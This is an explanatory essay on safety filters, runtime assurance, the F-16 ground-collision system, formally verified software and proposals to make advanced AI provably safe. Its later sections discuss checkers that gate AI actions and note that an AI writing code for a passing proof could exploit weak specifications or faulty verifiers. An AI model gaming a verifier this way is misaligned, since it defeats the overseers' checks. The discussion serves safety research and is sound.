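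h(f(x, u)) ≥ (1 − γ)·h(x)

where f(x, u) is the next state according to the model and γ is a constant above 0 and at most 1. If *h* is not negative now, it cannot be negative at the next step. Among the allowed commands, the filter picks the one closest to what the learned policy wanted.

For a robot near a wall, *h* might be its distance from the wall in metres. If *u* is how far it moves towards the wall in one step, the condition becomes u ≤ γ·h. With γ = 0.2, the robot may move at most 2 metres when it is 10 metres away, and 1 metre when it is 5 metres away. If the policy outputs a 3-metre move at a distance of 10 metres, the filter reduces it to 2 metres. The filter intervenes gradually, whereas Simplex switches abruptly.

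Finding *h* is harder for a machine with momentum, because a fast robot may be unable to stop in time even when it is far from the wall. A computer can calculate the exact set of recoverable states on a grid, but *Physical AI* (2026) notes that the amount of computation grows exponentially with the number of state variables. With 100 grid points per variable, two variables need 10,000 points and six need a trillion.

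### Monitors from a verified model

ModelPlex, Mitsch and Platzer's method, turns a proof about a model into checks that run while the machine operates. A controller monitor checks that the proof covers the chosen action. A model monitor then checks that the machine moved as the model's equations predict. If a car travelling at 10 metres per second accelerates at 2 metres per second squared for one second, the equations predict that it will travel 11 metres in that second. If it travels 12 metres, the model is wrong and the proof no longer covers the car.

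In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Formal Methods*, Fulton and Platzer (2018) used both monitors to train a reinforcement learning agent. While observations match the model, the agent may take only actions that the controller monitor allows. If they stop matching, the agent may take any action, because a wrong model can't justify forbidding actions. Fulton and Platzer call this approach "justified speculative control". They proved that the agent never reaches an unsafe state, even during training, if the model is accurate.

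The method was tested on a simulated car that had to follow another without hitting it or losing it. The table shows the results from 12,848 starting states after 100,000 training steps. In the last two rows, a fault with a 5% probability shortened the gap between the cars by 2 units.

| Environment | Learner | Crashed | Lost the other car | Followed well |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matches the model | Ordinary | 10,492 | 2,284 | 72 |
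| Matches the model | Monitored | 0 | 12,375 | 473 |
| With faults | Ordinary | 10,561 | 2,242 | 45 |
| With faults | Monitored | 5 | 12,359 | 484 |

The guarantee held except when faults made its assumption false, and even then crashes were rare. At a fault rate of 50%, the monitored learner crashed from 41 starting states. A version that rewarded the agent for returning to situations the model describes crashed from 34. But even without faults, the monitored car was of little use, because it braked too much and lost the other car from 96% of the starting states.

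### What the guarantee needs

All these designs need a good enough model, an accurate reading of the state, a safe action that is always available, and enough time to take it. The machine must also start in a safe state. The heater example in the first section showed how wrong readings and delays make a filter fail. A wrong model can also leave the filter without a safe action. This happens to the robot near the wall if its policy always takes the largest step the filter allows.

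If the floor slopes and the robot rolls an extra half metre per step, a filter that ignores the slope can let it hit the wall on the eighth step when it starts 10 metres away. The usual remedy, set out in *Anytime-Valid Certification of Robustness Margins for Safe Control via E-Values* (2026), is to subtract a margin for model error from the left side of the condition. With a margin of half a metre, the largest allowed step is 0.2h − 0.5. This is negative within 2.5 metres of the wall, so the robot has to back away. If it can stop but not reverse, no command there satisfies the condition.

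*Output Feedback Backup Control Barrier Functions* (2026) handles measurement errors by keeping the estimated state inside a set chosen so that the true state must also be safe. Such caution reduces performance. *Learning-Based Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions for Obstacle Avoidance under State Estimation Error* (2026) tested filters in simulated obstacle courses, where existing ones either avoided collisions by being too conservative or performed well but collided. A new filter that learns how to allow for the estimation error avoided collisions while performing well, and also ran on hardware.

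*Physical AI* warns that a fault in shared power, memory or state estimation can disable a policy and its safeguard together. A second copy of a learned component may not help, because both copies can have the same design fault. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) therefore pairs learned perception with a different kind of algorithm.

### Automatic ground collision avoidance

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) on F-16 fighters probably has the best-documented service record of any backup controller, though it overrules a human pilot, not a learned controller. It is meant to stop pilots from flying a working aircraft into the ground when they are disoriented or have passed out under high acceleration. According to the Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*, such crashes account for 75% of F-16 deaths.

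*Automatic Collision Avoidance Technology / Fighter Risk Reduction Project* (Skoog, 2009) describes how the system works. It reduces a digital map of the terrain ahead to a profile of the highest point at each distance. It then predicts the path the aircraft would follow if a recovery began now. The predicted recovery includes a short delay, a roll to wings level, a pull-up at 5 g (five times the force of gravity) and a climb, and the prediction accounts for the aircraft's weight, load and available thrust. The system takes control at the last moment when this path still clears the terrain with an allowance for error, and hands control back once the danger has passed.

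Pilots can switch the system off, so it might have saved nobody if it had annoyed them. Lyons, Ho and colleagues (2015), in *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System*, interviewed 15 test pilots and found that the absence of false alarms mattered most to their trust. The developers measured what pilots would tolerate by having them fly towards terrain and pull up at their own comfort limit. The "nuisance budget" was the time between that limit and the last moment at which a full-strength recovery would just clear the ground. An automatic recovery that starts within that time should not feel premature.

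FlightGlobal described an earlier version, then being tested, that let the pilot set a minimum height instead. Height is a poor trigger because an aircraft losing 600 feet per second falls 900 feet in 1.5 seconds, while an aircraft losing 60 feet per second falls only 90. A 900-foot trigger would keep interrupting low-level flight, and a 90-foot trigger would act far too late in a steep dive.

The designers ranked doing no harm first, not impeding the pilot second, and preventing collisions third. In a typical safety theorem, "never hit the ground" would have come first. The ranking meant accepting that the system would fail to prevent some collisions, and its design target was to prevent up to 98% of past accidents of this type.

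### Testing and service record

Testing supplied most of the assurance. Skoog's briefing reports more than 2,500 automatic recoveries over 22 years on one test F-16, including a real rescue of the aircraft in 1995. For the production version, engineers simulated every test run before flying it. They started with at least 4 seconds to spare before a recovery would come too late, then reduced this margin in stages to no less than 1.5 seconds. They also separately measured the errors in navigation, terrain data and the autopilot, which a proof would have to assume. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Safety First* reports that the programme included 141 flight hours and about 1,600 automatic recoveries.

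No published proof appears to cover the whole fielded system. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) uses the system's fixed roll-and-pull maneuver as an example of a Simplex backup, so the system's record supports the Simplex design but provides little evidence about whether safety proofs hold up.

The US Air Force began fitting the system to its Block 40 and 50 F-16s in September 2014. The Air Force Research Laboratory credits it with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since then, while Lockheed Martin, the manufacturer, counts 12 aircraft and 13 pilots in *Auto GCAS*. Neither page is dated, so the difference may reflect a later rescue. Calculating a success rate would also require the number of times an aircraft with a working system hit the ground.

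Some of the rescues are hard to dispute. Popular Science's *AGCAS technology saves pilots' lives* reports that two pilots passed out over a Nevada range in separate incidents. AGCAS took over at about 2,600 feet above the ground in one case and 4,000 feet in the other, and both pilots regained consciousness during the pull-up.

The F-35 received the system in 2019. In September 2026 Aviation Week reported that the US Navy would begin installing it on two more types of jet, and in December the Israeli newspaper Maariv reported a contract to fit a system of this kind to Israel's F-16s.

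### When the instruments fail

The *United States Air Force Aircraft Accident Investigation Board Report* on a crash near Osan Air Base, South Korea, on 6 May 2023 describes a clear failure of the state reading. Eleven seconds after take-off, in cloud, an F-16 partly lost electrical power. At the same moment, Auto GCAS reported a failure, which also disabled a recovery function the pilot could have triggered. The main attitude display kept showing a false horizon without warning. The disoriented pilot descended until there was no room to recover, then ejected 710 feet above the ground with minor injuries.

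A system working from the same false horizon might have rolled the aircraft the wrong way, so shutting off was arguably better and consistent with the rule to do no harm. But the power loss both disoriented the pilot and disabled the safeguard against disorientation.

The Air Force's *United States Air Force Aircraft Accident Investigation Board Report* (2021) on a fatal night crash in Michigan suggests that this combination may not be a freak event. The pilot became disoriented in cloud after trying to realign the navigation system without satellite signals. Auto GCAS is not known to have failed in the crash, but any similar system would have had doubtful data on that flight.

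The system is also not designed to prevent collisions with other aircraft or make up for a dead engine. Lyons and colleagues warn that pilots who trust it too much may fly more aggressively, which would undermine the designers' assumption that pilots fly as they did before the system was installed.

### Which other systems share these conditions

Auto GCAS has lasted in service largely because its task is unusually favourable. It deals with one hazard, the ground, which does not move. Engineers know the physics of the aircraft well, the instruments normally measure its state, and one simple manoeuvre is nearly always right.

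Google's data-centre cooling, covered earlier, shares most of these advantages and has far more time for recovery. Large transport aircraft can also fly into the ground, but cannot pull up as sharply as a fighter. *Multi-Trajectory Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System with Flight Tests (Project Have ESCAPE)* (Trombetta, 2016) therefore studied systems that choose among several escape paths. ACAS Xu has to avoid an aircraft that may turn, so no single manoeuvre suits every encounter.

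Driverless cars face many hazards at once, and their sensors cannot measure what other people intend to do. Their backup actions can also cause harm. In 2023, a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian while pulling over, which is normally a safe response to a collision. Even stopping can be dangerous for a walking humanoid robot, which may fall if it freezes mid-stride.

AI systems that write text or run code are even less like the F-16. They have no equivalent of altitude to measure, and no equations of motion predict what their output will lead people to do. This is a problem for the "gatekeeper" that some researchers propose for advanced AI. Stopping such a system is simple, but it does not recall a sent email or restore a deleted file.

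## Verified conventional software

The F-16's ground-avoidance system owes its record to testing, and no proof of the whole system has been published. Engineers have proved the code correct for some programs without learned parts, and advocates of provably safe AI cite these programs as the success story. The programs are a useful comparison because most of the difficulties in the earlier sections are absent or much smaller for them.

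### The dispute over program proofs

Computer scientists disagreed early on about whether such proofs were worth having. In *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* (1979), De Millo, Lipton and Perlis argued that proofs would never do for software what they do for mathematics. Mathematicians come to trust a theorem by discussing it, using it and connecting it to other results, and few people would do that for a long, dull proof about one program. Real programs also have complicated specifications and keep changing. De Millo and colleagues predicted that an automatic verifier would never return "verified" for a real program, because any sufficiently large and complex human product has faults.

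Leslie Lamport, a computer scientist who replied to the article in a *Letter to the Editor*, later commented that it made excellent observations but contrasted sensible engineers who ignored verification with the most naive supporters of verification, of whom there were "quite a few".

Fetzer (1988) made a more philosophical objection in *Program verification*. He argued that people can prove things about an algorithm because it is a logical structure, but that no deduction can guarantee the events a running program causes in a physical machine. An angry reply, *Editorial Process Verification*, said that Fetzer had misrepresented the field and that the field had never aimed at an absolute guarantee.

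Fetzer was right about the logic, as the heater example in the first section showed. But his objection applies equally to bridge calculations, which engineers still find useful. The reply to Fetzer was a fair description of researchers, but less so of their audience. In February 2018, Murray and van Oorschot found more than 8,300 web pages that mentioned seL4, a verified operating-system kernel, alongside terms such as "unhackable" or "bug free".

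The prediction about the verifier has not held up. seL4, which has about 10,000 lines of C, has been verified. Software now checks each step of such proofs, so people don't have to read them. They still have to understand what the theorem claims, which can take a long time. Murray and van Oorschot report that Benjamin Pierce, a leading researcher in the field, needed about a week to understand seL4's main theorem well enough to teach it.

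### CompCert and random testing

A compiler translates source code into instructions for a processor. CompCert is a compiler for a large subset of the C language, and its developer, Xavier Leroy, proved that the instructions it produces behave as the source code requires. *The HACMS program* (Fisher, Launchbury and Richards, 2017) reports that the compiler and its proof took three person-years, and that the code it produces runs about 12% slower than code from a standard compiler at a common optimisation setting.

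Yang, Chen and colleagues (*Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, 2011) tested CompCert and ten other compilers with randomly generated programs. They compiled each program with several compilers, ran the results and compared the outputs. If one output differed from the rest, its compiler was probably at fault. Over three years they reported more than 325 bugs, and every compiler they tested silently produced wrong code at some point.

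CompCert's bugs were in places that its proof did not cover. Six were in the front end, the part that first interprets the source code, which was then unverified. One affected the comparison −1 <= (1 && x). The right-hand side is always 0 or 1, so the comparison is true, but the code CompCert produced returned false. Two more bugs came from the formal model of the PowerPC processor, which omitted the limit on how large a number can fit in one instruction. The assembler, another program in the toolchain, caught the oversized numbers. The developer later extended the proof to cover more of the front end.

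Yang and colleagues tested CompCert with random programs for about six years of processor time and found no bugs in its middle stages, which rearrange code to make it faster. The programs contained no floating-point numbers, strings or recursion, so the search would have missed bugs that only those features trigger. The result is still unusually good evidence for a proof, because the same search found bugs in the middle stages of every other compiler tested.

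### Sixteen bugs in three distributed systems

In a distributed system, several servers keep copies of the same data and follow a protocol to stay consistent when machines crash or messages get lost. *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) examined three verified systems and found 16 bugs.

| System | Code connecting to network and disk | Specification | Verification tools | Protocol |
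|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verdi | 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Chapar | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| IronFleet | 0 | 1 | 3 | 0 |

The connecting code was mostly unverified and did not behave as the verified code required. Verdi's server crashed when a single network read returned only part of a request. It also erased the old copy of its state before the new one was safely on disk, so a crash between the two steps lost data. One fault was in code generated from the verified part itself. Helping a server catch up on more than 500,000 missed requests exhausted another server's memory, which the proof did not cover.

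IronFleet's build tool reported success if the component that searches for proofs crashed, even when the program being checked asserted something false. The copy of that component supplied with IronFleet did crash, because IronFleet's developers had packaged it with incompatible libraries.

IronFleet's specification was also weaker than a user might expect. Networks sometimes deliver a request twice, so the server contained code to avoid carrying it out twice. Fonseca and colleagues disabled this protection by changing seven lines, and the altered server still passed verification. The developers replied that they had known of the omission and did not regard it as a bug, but they added a comment to the code documenting the omission.

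The last column of the table is the main argument for verification. Fonseca and colleagues looked specifically for protocol bugs during a study of more than eight months and found none in the verified systems. Bug reports for four widely used unverified systems listed 12 protocol bugs in a single year. The totals are not comparable, because the unverified systems were larger and had many more users, while the verified ones were research prototypes. The team's testing toolkit for the unproved parts could detect 13 of the 16 bugs they found, so ordinary testing of those parts would have caught most of them.

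### What the seL4 proof covers

seL4 is a microkernel, the small core of an operating system that has full control of the processor and keeps other programs apart. Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues (2009), in *seL4*, proved that its C code does what a formal specification says. Among other things, this rules out buffer overflows, a type of memory error that attackers often exploit. Later proofs showed that the kernel enforces access rules and can prevent one program from reading another's data, and that the compiled code matches the C. Fisher and colleagues put the effort at two person-years to design and write the kernel and 11 more to prove it correct. The proof has about 480,000 lines, or 48 for each line of code.

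The project publishes its assumptions in seL4's *What the Proofs Assume*. The main ones are:

- About 340 lines of low-level ARM code are correct.
- About 1,200 lines of start-up code leave the kernel in the right initial state.
- The hardware works as the model predicts, and the kernel manages the processor's caches correctly.
- Devices that can write directly to memory are absent or well behaved.
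- For the proof about secrecy only, the model contains every channel through which information could leak.

The project writes of the last assumption, "We know this not to be the case." The proof covers information that programs leave in the kernel's storage, but not information they reveal through timing.

In January 2018 researchers disclosed Spectre and Meltdown, attacks that use timing to reveal data. A modern processor guesses which instructions will come next and runs them early. If the guess is wrong, it discards the results, but the data it fetched may remain in the cache, a small, fast memory. An attacker can then work out what the data was by measuring which later reads are quick. Murray and van Oorschot describe a program that checks a position in a list before reading it. In a model of the processor that leaves out guessing, the program never reads past the end of the list, but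 a real processor may fetch that data before the check has finished.

The attacks did not contradict seL4's theorems, because its developers had excluded timing from the proofs. But someone who chose a kernel with a secrecy proof presumably wanted protection from such leaks too. The April 2018 release of seL4 added defences for x86 processors, the type in most PCs. Heiser and colleagues (2020), who include seL4 researchers, wrote that "we have been negligent" in dismissing the wider problem as too hard or uninteresting.

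*Time Protection* (Ge, Yarom et al., 2018) aims to add timing guarantees comparable to those for memory. A malicious program with access to a secret can leak it to a spy program on the same processor. It signals a 1 by filling the cache and a 0 by leaving it alone, and the spy reads the signal by timing its own work. To stop this, the kernel gives each program its own part of the larger caches. It clears the smaller ones whenever it switches programs, then waits until a fixed time so that the length of the switch reveals nothing.

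The kernel cannot do this without help from the hardware. Sison (2026), in *Two interfaces for seL4 kernel verification*, reports that the x86 and ARM processors the researchers tested had no instruction to clear some of these components, so some leaks could not be closed. An experimental processor now has the missing instructions, but the proof is still in progress. Sison also reports that programmers rely on the kernel's English reference manual, but nobody has yet fully proved that the formal specification delivers what the manual describes.

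seL4's verification also covers only certain configurations of the kernel. In November 2025 the seL4 project announced a fix for a fault that let a program crash the kernel. The fault had been present in versions 4.0.0 to 13.0.0, but only in unverified x86 configurations with hardware support for virtual machines.

### The HACMS attack tests

In 2012, the US defence research agency DARPA started the High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems programme (HACMS), which put verified software on vehicles and hired professionals to attack it. The attackers first had six weeks with the unmodified vehicles, their documents and their source code, and found serious weaknesses in every vehicle. They could take control of a small quadcopter in flight and crash its operator's computer.

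Engineers then rewrote much of the quadcopter's software with tools that rule out common memory errors, and proved that it ignored any message without valid credentials. The attackers spent another six weeks with full access to the design and code but could not break in.

The second round also included Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a helicopter large enough to carry two pilots. Its mission computer ran seL4 with two compartments, one for the critical code and one for ordinary, unverified software. The attackers tried to break in remotely and failed. DARPA then gave them administrator rights inside the unverified compartment. According to Fisher and colleagues, the attackers could not get out of it or disturb either aircraft's flight. On the quadcopter, they destroyed the camera software from inside the compartment during a flight, but the aircraft kept flying.

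In this design, the kernel restricts unverified software roughly as a safety filter restricts a learned controller. The tests were demanding because the attackers started with the source code and access to part of the onboard system, which real attackers seldom have. But the tests excluded attacks on the hardware, and Fisher and two co-authors were part of the programme they wrote about.

The attackers' final report, Draper Laboratory's *The Fracture Project* (2017), is more mixed. It credits the engineers with "an unprecedented level of security against many important classes of attack", but lists remaining weaknesses. An aircraft, unnamed in the report, left the area its software was supposed to keep it in. The attackers could also make a ground vehicle crash into obstacles because its software poorly modeled how quickly it could slow down. Radio communications stayed vulnerable, partly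 because DARPA had put much of that problem out of scope. Non-expert users of the tools sometimes believed they had guarantees that they did not have.

DARPA says that parts of the government and industry have since adopted the HACMS tools. In 2025, *US Air Force Reaper Drones to Test New Anti-Hacking Software*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, reported on a follow-up and stated that formal methods remove the need for debugging because they prove the absence of bugs. That claim is too strong given the experience of HACMS, where no proof about code would have corrected the ground vehicle's braking figures.

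### How far the comparison carries over

Some conventional programs are easier to specify than most learned ones. A compiler's specification fits in one sentence: the output must behave as the source does. Fisher and colleagues point out that a microkernel has no specification that short, and suggest this is one reason seL4 took so much more work than CompCert. No one has an exact specification for a network that recognises pedestrians.

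Conventional software also runs in an environment that is easier to model. Manufacturers design processors to match a written instruction set, while nobody designs traffic to match a model. Even so, Spectre exploited processor behaviour that the instruction set left out, and Verdi's developers misjudged networks and disks, which programmers have used for decades.

Proofs about conventional software also hold up partly because a program stays the same until someone edits it, unlike the adaptive controllers of the 1980s. That isn't enough by itself, since the collision-avoidance networks covered earlier were also frozen and still steered drones into near-collisions.

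Proofs have held up well for requirements about what happens inside a computer, such as which program may write to which part of memory, but less well for requirements about a road or an airspace. The HACMS ground vehicle had that problem even without machine learning, so the difference between conventional and learned software does not fully explain which proofs hold up.

### When AI writes the code and the proof

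AI systems can now write programs together with their proofs, which could remove the biggest practical obstacle to verifying software, the labour of writing proofs. The proof for seL4 took 11 person-years. A proof checker applies the same rules whoever wrote the proof, so a developer would not need to trust the AI's reasoning. AI's ability to write proofs is one reason that people who worry about AI are interested in verified software, including those behind a British programme covered in a later section.

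The developer would need to trust the specification more than before. IronFleet's programmers included protection against duplicate requests, although their specification did not require it, because they knew what such a server is for. An AI system that aims only for a passing proof has no reason to include this protection, and the seven-line change suggests that the verifier would accept the program without it. Faulty tools carry a similar risk. A person might become suspicious when a build tool accepts everything, but an automated process that produces thousands of programs could treat each false pass as a success.

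## Proposals to make advanced AI provably safe

Some researchers want to guarantee that highly capable AI systems will not seriously harm people. In most of their proposals, a checker lets the neural network take an action only if a proof shows that the action is safe, while the network itself remains unproved. This is a safety filter on a much larger scale, because the proof may have to cover a laboratory or a power grid instead of one aircraft.

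### Machines that demand proofs

In the most ambitious proposal, *Provably safe systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) want powerful computers to run only programs that come with a formal proof that they meet a specification. George Necula proposed such "proof-carrying code" in the 1990s for simpler properties. Tegmark and Omohundro would extend it to physical devices through "provable contracts", rules enforced by secure hardware. A drone would not take off without the required proof, and a graphics processor would not run an uncertified AI program. Further contracts would control how people could change the rules.

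The proposal relies on proofs being far easier to check than to find. One checker for Metamath, a formal system that can express most of mathematics, has about 300 lines of code. People would have to understand the checker and the specification, but not the proof. They would not have to trust the AI system that wrote the proof, because that system, however capable, "can't do what is provably impossible".

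Most of the programs that run this way would be conventional code, because the inner workings of language models look too messy to verify. An AI system would write the code directly, or work out what a neural network had learned and translate that into code.

Tegmark and Omohundro argue that provable safety is the only path to controllable AI. They cite Gödel's completeness theorem, by which any statement true in every model of a set of axioms can be proved from those axioms. They conclude that if a safety property has no proof, there must be a way to violate it, which a hostile system may find.

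A "model" here is any world, real or imaginary, in which the axioms are true. If the axioms for the heater in the first section put no limit on how much the sun can warm the tank, no proof of safety exists. The theorem then correctly implies that the tank overheats in some world, but that world may have a much brighter sun than ours. A missing proof can therefore mean that the axioms are too weak, not that the tank is dangerous. The argument works best for software, where the axioms can describe the program almost completely, and is much weaker for a biology laboratory.

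### World model, specification and verifier

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* describes a broader family of designs built from the world model, specification and verifier introduced in the first section. The verifier produces an auditable certificate that the system meets the specification in that world model. The guarantee must be quantitative, but it may be a probability.

The paper grades world models, specifications and verifiers by how much assurance each gives. World models have levels 0 to 5, starting with no explicit model. A learned simulator that nobody can interpret is near the bottom. Causal models checked by human experts rank higher, and models verified against the laws of physics rank higher still. Specifications have levels 0 to 7, and the top level would capture everything people want, which is probably unattainable. Verifiers have levels 0 to 10, from no quantitative guarantee,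 through testing and statistical bounds, to formal proof.

These scales let engineers start with something achievable and improve one component at a time, but the word "guaranteed" then covers a wide range of assurance. A formal proof about a learned simulator has a high verifier level, but it is little evidence about the real world if the simulator is wrong.

### Bounds from many theories

Nobody may know which world model is right. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, therefore propose a checker that considers many theories of the world at once. It gives each theory a starting weight, then raises the weights of theories that predict the data well and lowers the others. For each proposed action, it finds the theory with the largest value of

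(weight of the theory) × (probability of harm according to the theory)

and uses that theory's probability of harm as its bound. Suppose there are three theories and the checker blocks any action whose bound is above 1%.

| Theory | Probability of harm | Weight at first | Weight after more data |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1% | 0.90 | 0.979 |
| B | 2% | 0.09 | 0.020 |
| C | 50% | 0.01 | 0.001 |

At first, theory C has the largest product (0.01 × 0.5 = 0.005), so the bound is 50% and the checker blocks the action. With a weighted average of the three theories, the figure would have been 0.77% and the checker would have allowed the action. After more data, theory A has the largest product, and the bound falls to 0.1%.

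The proof assumes that the true theory has at least as much weight as any other. The chosen theory's weight multiplied by its probability of harm is at least as large as the same product for the true theory. Since the chosen theory's weight is no larger, its probability of harm must be at least as high. The bound therefore holds for every possible action.

With enough independent observations, the true theory gets the most weight, but the theorem does not give the number needed. If C were true and unlucky data had reduced its weight to 0.001, the checker would report a risk of 0.1% for an action with a 50% chance of causing harm. Bengio and colleagues also derive bounds for observations that are not independent, which matters because an agent's actions affect what it observes next.

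All of these bounds require the true theory to have some weight from the start. If it is missing from the list of candidates, no amount of data can add it. The developer does not have to write a definition of harm, but the checker needs data about it, and the paper leaves collecting those data to future work.

### A machine that refuses to make dangerous DNA

Tegmark and Omohundro use DNA synthesis machines as an example, as does *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*. A customer sends the machine a sequence of the letters A, C, G and T, and the machine builds the molecule. An AI system might help a terrorist design a virus, so the machine should refuse dangerous orders. How hard it is to prove that the machine will refuse them depends on what "dangerous" means.

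| Specification | World model | What someone has to measure |
|---|---|---|
| The machine makes only sequences on an approved list | The control computer, its program and the machine's chemistry | Whether the hardware matches its design, and how often the chemistry adds a wrong letter |
| The machine makes nothing that could help a virus enter a human cell | How the proteins that a sequence encodes interact with the surfaces of human cells | Which molecules those surfaces carry, and what binds to them |
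| The risk of harmful use stays below a stated limit | All of the above, plus the human body, the spread of disease and the customer | Immunity, differences between people, and what customers intend |

The approved list is the easiest version to formalise. The specification is that the machine makes a sequence only if it is on the list. A proof would resemble those for seL4 and the HACMS aircraft. Supporters of the proposals have said they had this version in mind, with a biosafety board deciding what goes on the list.

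The specification has to restrict the commands to the machine, or allow small errors in the product. If the chemistry adds one wrong letter in 1,000, about 18% of the molecules in a 200-letter order will contain at least one error and so may not be on the list. Nearly every new research design would also have to wait for approval, because there are about 10¹²⁰ possible sequences of 200 letters and the list can include very few of them. The proof does not cover the board's judgement, including whether a customer could combine approved pieces into something harmful.

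The rule about cell entry is meant to avoid the need for a list. A virus that cannot enter human cells cannot infect anyone, so the checker does not have to simulate a whole body. It could compare each protein the sequence encodes with each protein on the surface of human cells, and refuse the order if any pair might let a virus in. This would also block some useful gene therapies, which have to enter cells to work.

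Influenza viruses attach to sugars on the cell surface. A world model that contained only proteins could leave these sugars out, and the proof would still be valid in that model. Whoever writes the model would have to know beforehand about the sugars and every other way a virus can enter a cell. The specification also leaves out toxins, which can kill without any virus.

The version about risk is closest to what people want. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* proposes keeping the risk of harmful applications below "a conservatively specified bound". Hatfield-Dodds (2024), in *Formal Verification is Overrated*, objects that proving DNA safe for humans would take "a thousand years of progress in microbiology", partly because biologists do not know what much of the body's genetic material does. This is a fair objection to the version about risk, but not to the approved list.

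### Can a proof cover the physical world?

Critics of these proposals argue that proofs apply to symbols rather than physical objects, and that no car or drone comes with a formal guarantee that it will never hurt anyone. They add that the threats people worry about most involve human bodies, minds and societies, which scientists cannot model precisely.

One of supporters' three replies is that a guarantee can be a probability, which answers the complaint that nobody can be certain about a physical system. But the probability also comes from the world model, and someone has to justify it. Suppose the heater's proof assumes that the sun adds more than 1 degree in at most one step in a million. To support this figure with 95% confidence, an engineer would have to observe about 3 million steps without such an event, in conditions like those in deployment.

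A world model can also be conservative, meaning that it may overestimate danger but never underestimates it. With such a model, a proof does not require a perfect simulation. The heater's proof, for example, needs only an upper limit on the sunshine, not a weather forecast. However, a conservative checker refuses many harmless actions. It can also be hard to know whether a model is conservative, as the influenza example shows.

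The last reply is that engineers can design systems to be easy to verify. Chip designers already follow rules that keep their circuits predictable. This is a good answer for things that people build, such as the DNA machine's control computer, but it does not help with viruses or customers, which engineers do not design.

Supporters generally consider the approach unsuitable for chatbots, because natural language is too open-ended for a formal definition of safety. They see more promise in using it for electrical grids and supply chains. This position is reasonable, but it excludes some of the most widely used AI systems and is hard to reconcile with the argument that proof is the only way to control highly capable AI.

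### Initial conditions and long periods

A world model describes how things change, so predicting an outcome also requires data about their initial state. Critics argue that nobody can collect enough of this data about a human body or brain. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* acknowledges this problem only in a footnote.

Supporters reply that a conservative model can work with a range of starting conditions. The heater's proof does this for every starting temperature up to 99 degrees, because the filter keeps all those possible temperatures within the limit as time passes. In other systems, small differences grow. If a measurement error can double every hour, the range of possible values is about 17 million times as wide after a day. A model that covers that range is still conservative, but it rules out almost nothing. The reply therefore answers the objection only for systems in which uncertainty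 stays small, and supporters acknowledge that the approach is a poor fit for chaotic ones.

Small risks also add up over time. Suppose an AI system makes one decision per second for ten years, or about 315 million decisions, and society will accept a 1% chance of disaster over the whole period. If the proof adds up the risks of the individual decisions, each one can carry a risk of at most about 3 in 100 billion.

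*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* suggests deploying a system for a limited period and shutting it down unless someone verifies it again. This makes each proof easier and lets engineers update the model with recent measurements. The approach suits a power grid, where a fault usually shows quickly and operators can switch to conventional controls. It suits DNA synthesis less well, because a dangerous piece of DNA might not harm anyone until long after the machine that made it has shut down.

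### Moving the difficulty into the world model

Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a popular tool for testing software, supports formal verification but thinks some papers claim too much for it. With a world model, a specification and a verifier, Hatfield-Dodds argues, "you haven't actually solved the problem, you've just moved it around a bit", because someone still has to show that the world model matches reality. Hatfield-Dodds would prefer researchers to study specific threats directly and ask why each would or would not be a problem.

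Supporters do not really deny that the difficulty moves. They reply that every approach to AI safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that they state theirs openly so that others can inspect them. Testing, the main alternative, gives no guarantee about untested situations. The reply succeeds as a comparison, and the earlier sections give it some support. Rohrs and colleagues could criticise the stability proofs for adaptive controllers because the theorems' assumptions were explicit.

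But the benefit probably shrinks as the model grows. A technician can check a handful of assumptions about a heater in an afternoon, but a model of how viruses interact with cells might contain millions, and few people would be qualified to check any of them. Nobody appears to have tested whether a formal model would reveal more errors than the same amount of work on specific threats.

Hatfield-Dodds also objects that large networks are "completely intractable to reason about", since even a small language model has billions of weights. Supporters answer that their checkers examine a network's proposed actions, not its weights. This is a good answer for the designs that use a checker, but not for the plan to translate a network's knowledge into verified code.

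One proposal is that people could rely on narrow, verified tools instead of generally capable AI agents. Hatfield-Dodds doubts that explicit software, even if AI helps to develop it, will outperform machine learning at the tasks machine learning does best. A tool is also easy to turn into an agent, because a user can ask it for the best next action, carry out the answer and repeat. Secure hardware might block this if every powerful computer had it, but governments and manufacturers would have to agree to that, and no proof can ensure that they will.

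A proof about a machine also has to apply to the machine that is actually deployed. Its circuits might differ from the design, or someone might have altered them. Supporters suggest cryptographic signatures and hardware that erases its secret keys when someone tampers with it. Tegmark and Omohundro list provable tamper detection and trustworthy sensors among the unsolved problems.

### Proofs from interpretability

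Other researchers try to prove properties of the network itself using mechanistic interpretability, which studies how a network's weights produce its behaviour. For *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), Gross, Agrawal and colleagues trained 151 small transformers, the type of network behind chatbots, to pick the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. Each network had 8,320 weights.

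The team worked out how the networks did this. The networks gave each number about 3.4 times as much attention as a number lower by one, and copied the number that got the most attention. The team used this to shorten the proofs.

| Type of proof | Calculations needed | Average accuracy proved |
|---|---|---|
| Run the network on all 16.8 million inputs | About 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Analyse three parts of the network separately | About 34 million | 95.3% |
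| Also use more of what the team had learned | About 2 million | 70.2% |

The shorter proofs are weaker because the team's explanation of the network was wrong in many small ways. The team could not describe any pattern in these errors, so a proof had to allow for all of them pushing in the worst direction. Suppose 100 parts of a network each contribute an error of 1 in a random direction. The errors mostly cancel, and the total is typically around 10. Without information about the directions, a proof has to allow for a total of 100. In a network with many layers, such allowances can quickly become so large that the bound is useless.

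A guarantee of average accuracy also does not guarantee safety. Even with the 95.3% proof, the system could still give wrong answers on nearly 800,000 inputs. The proof does not identify those inputs, and an attacker would look for them.

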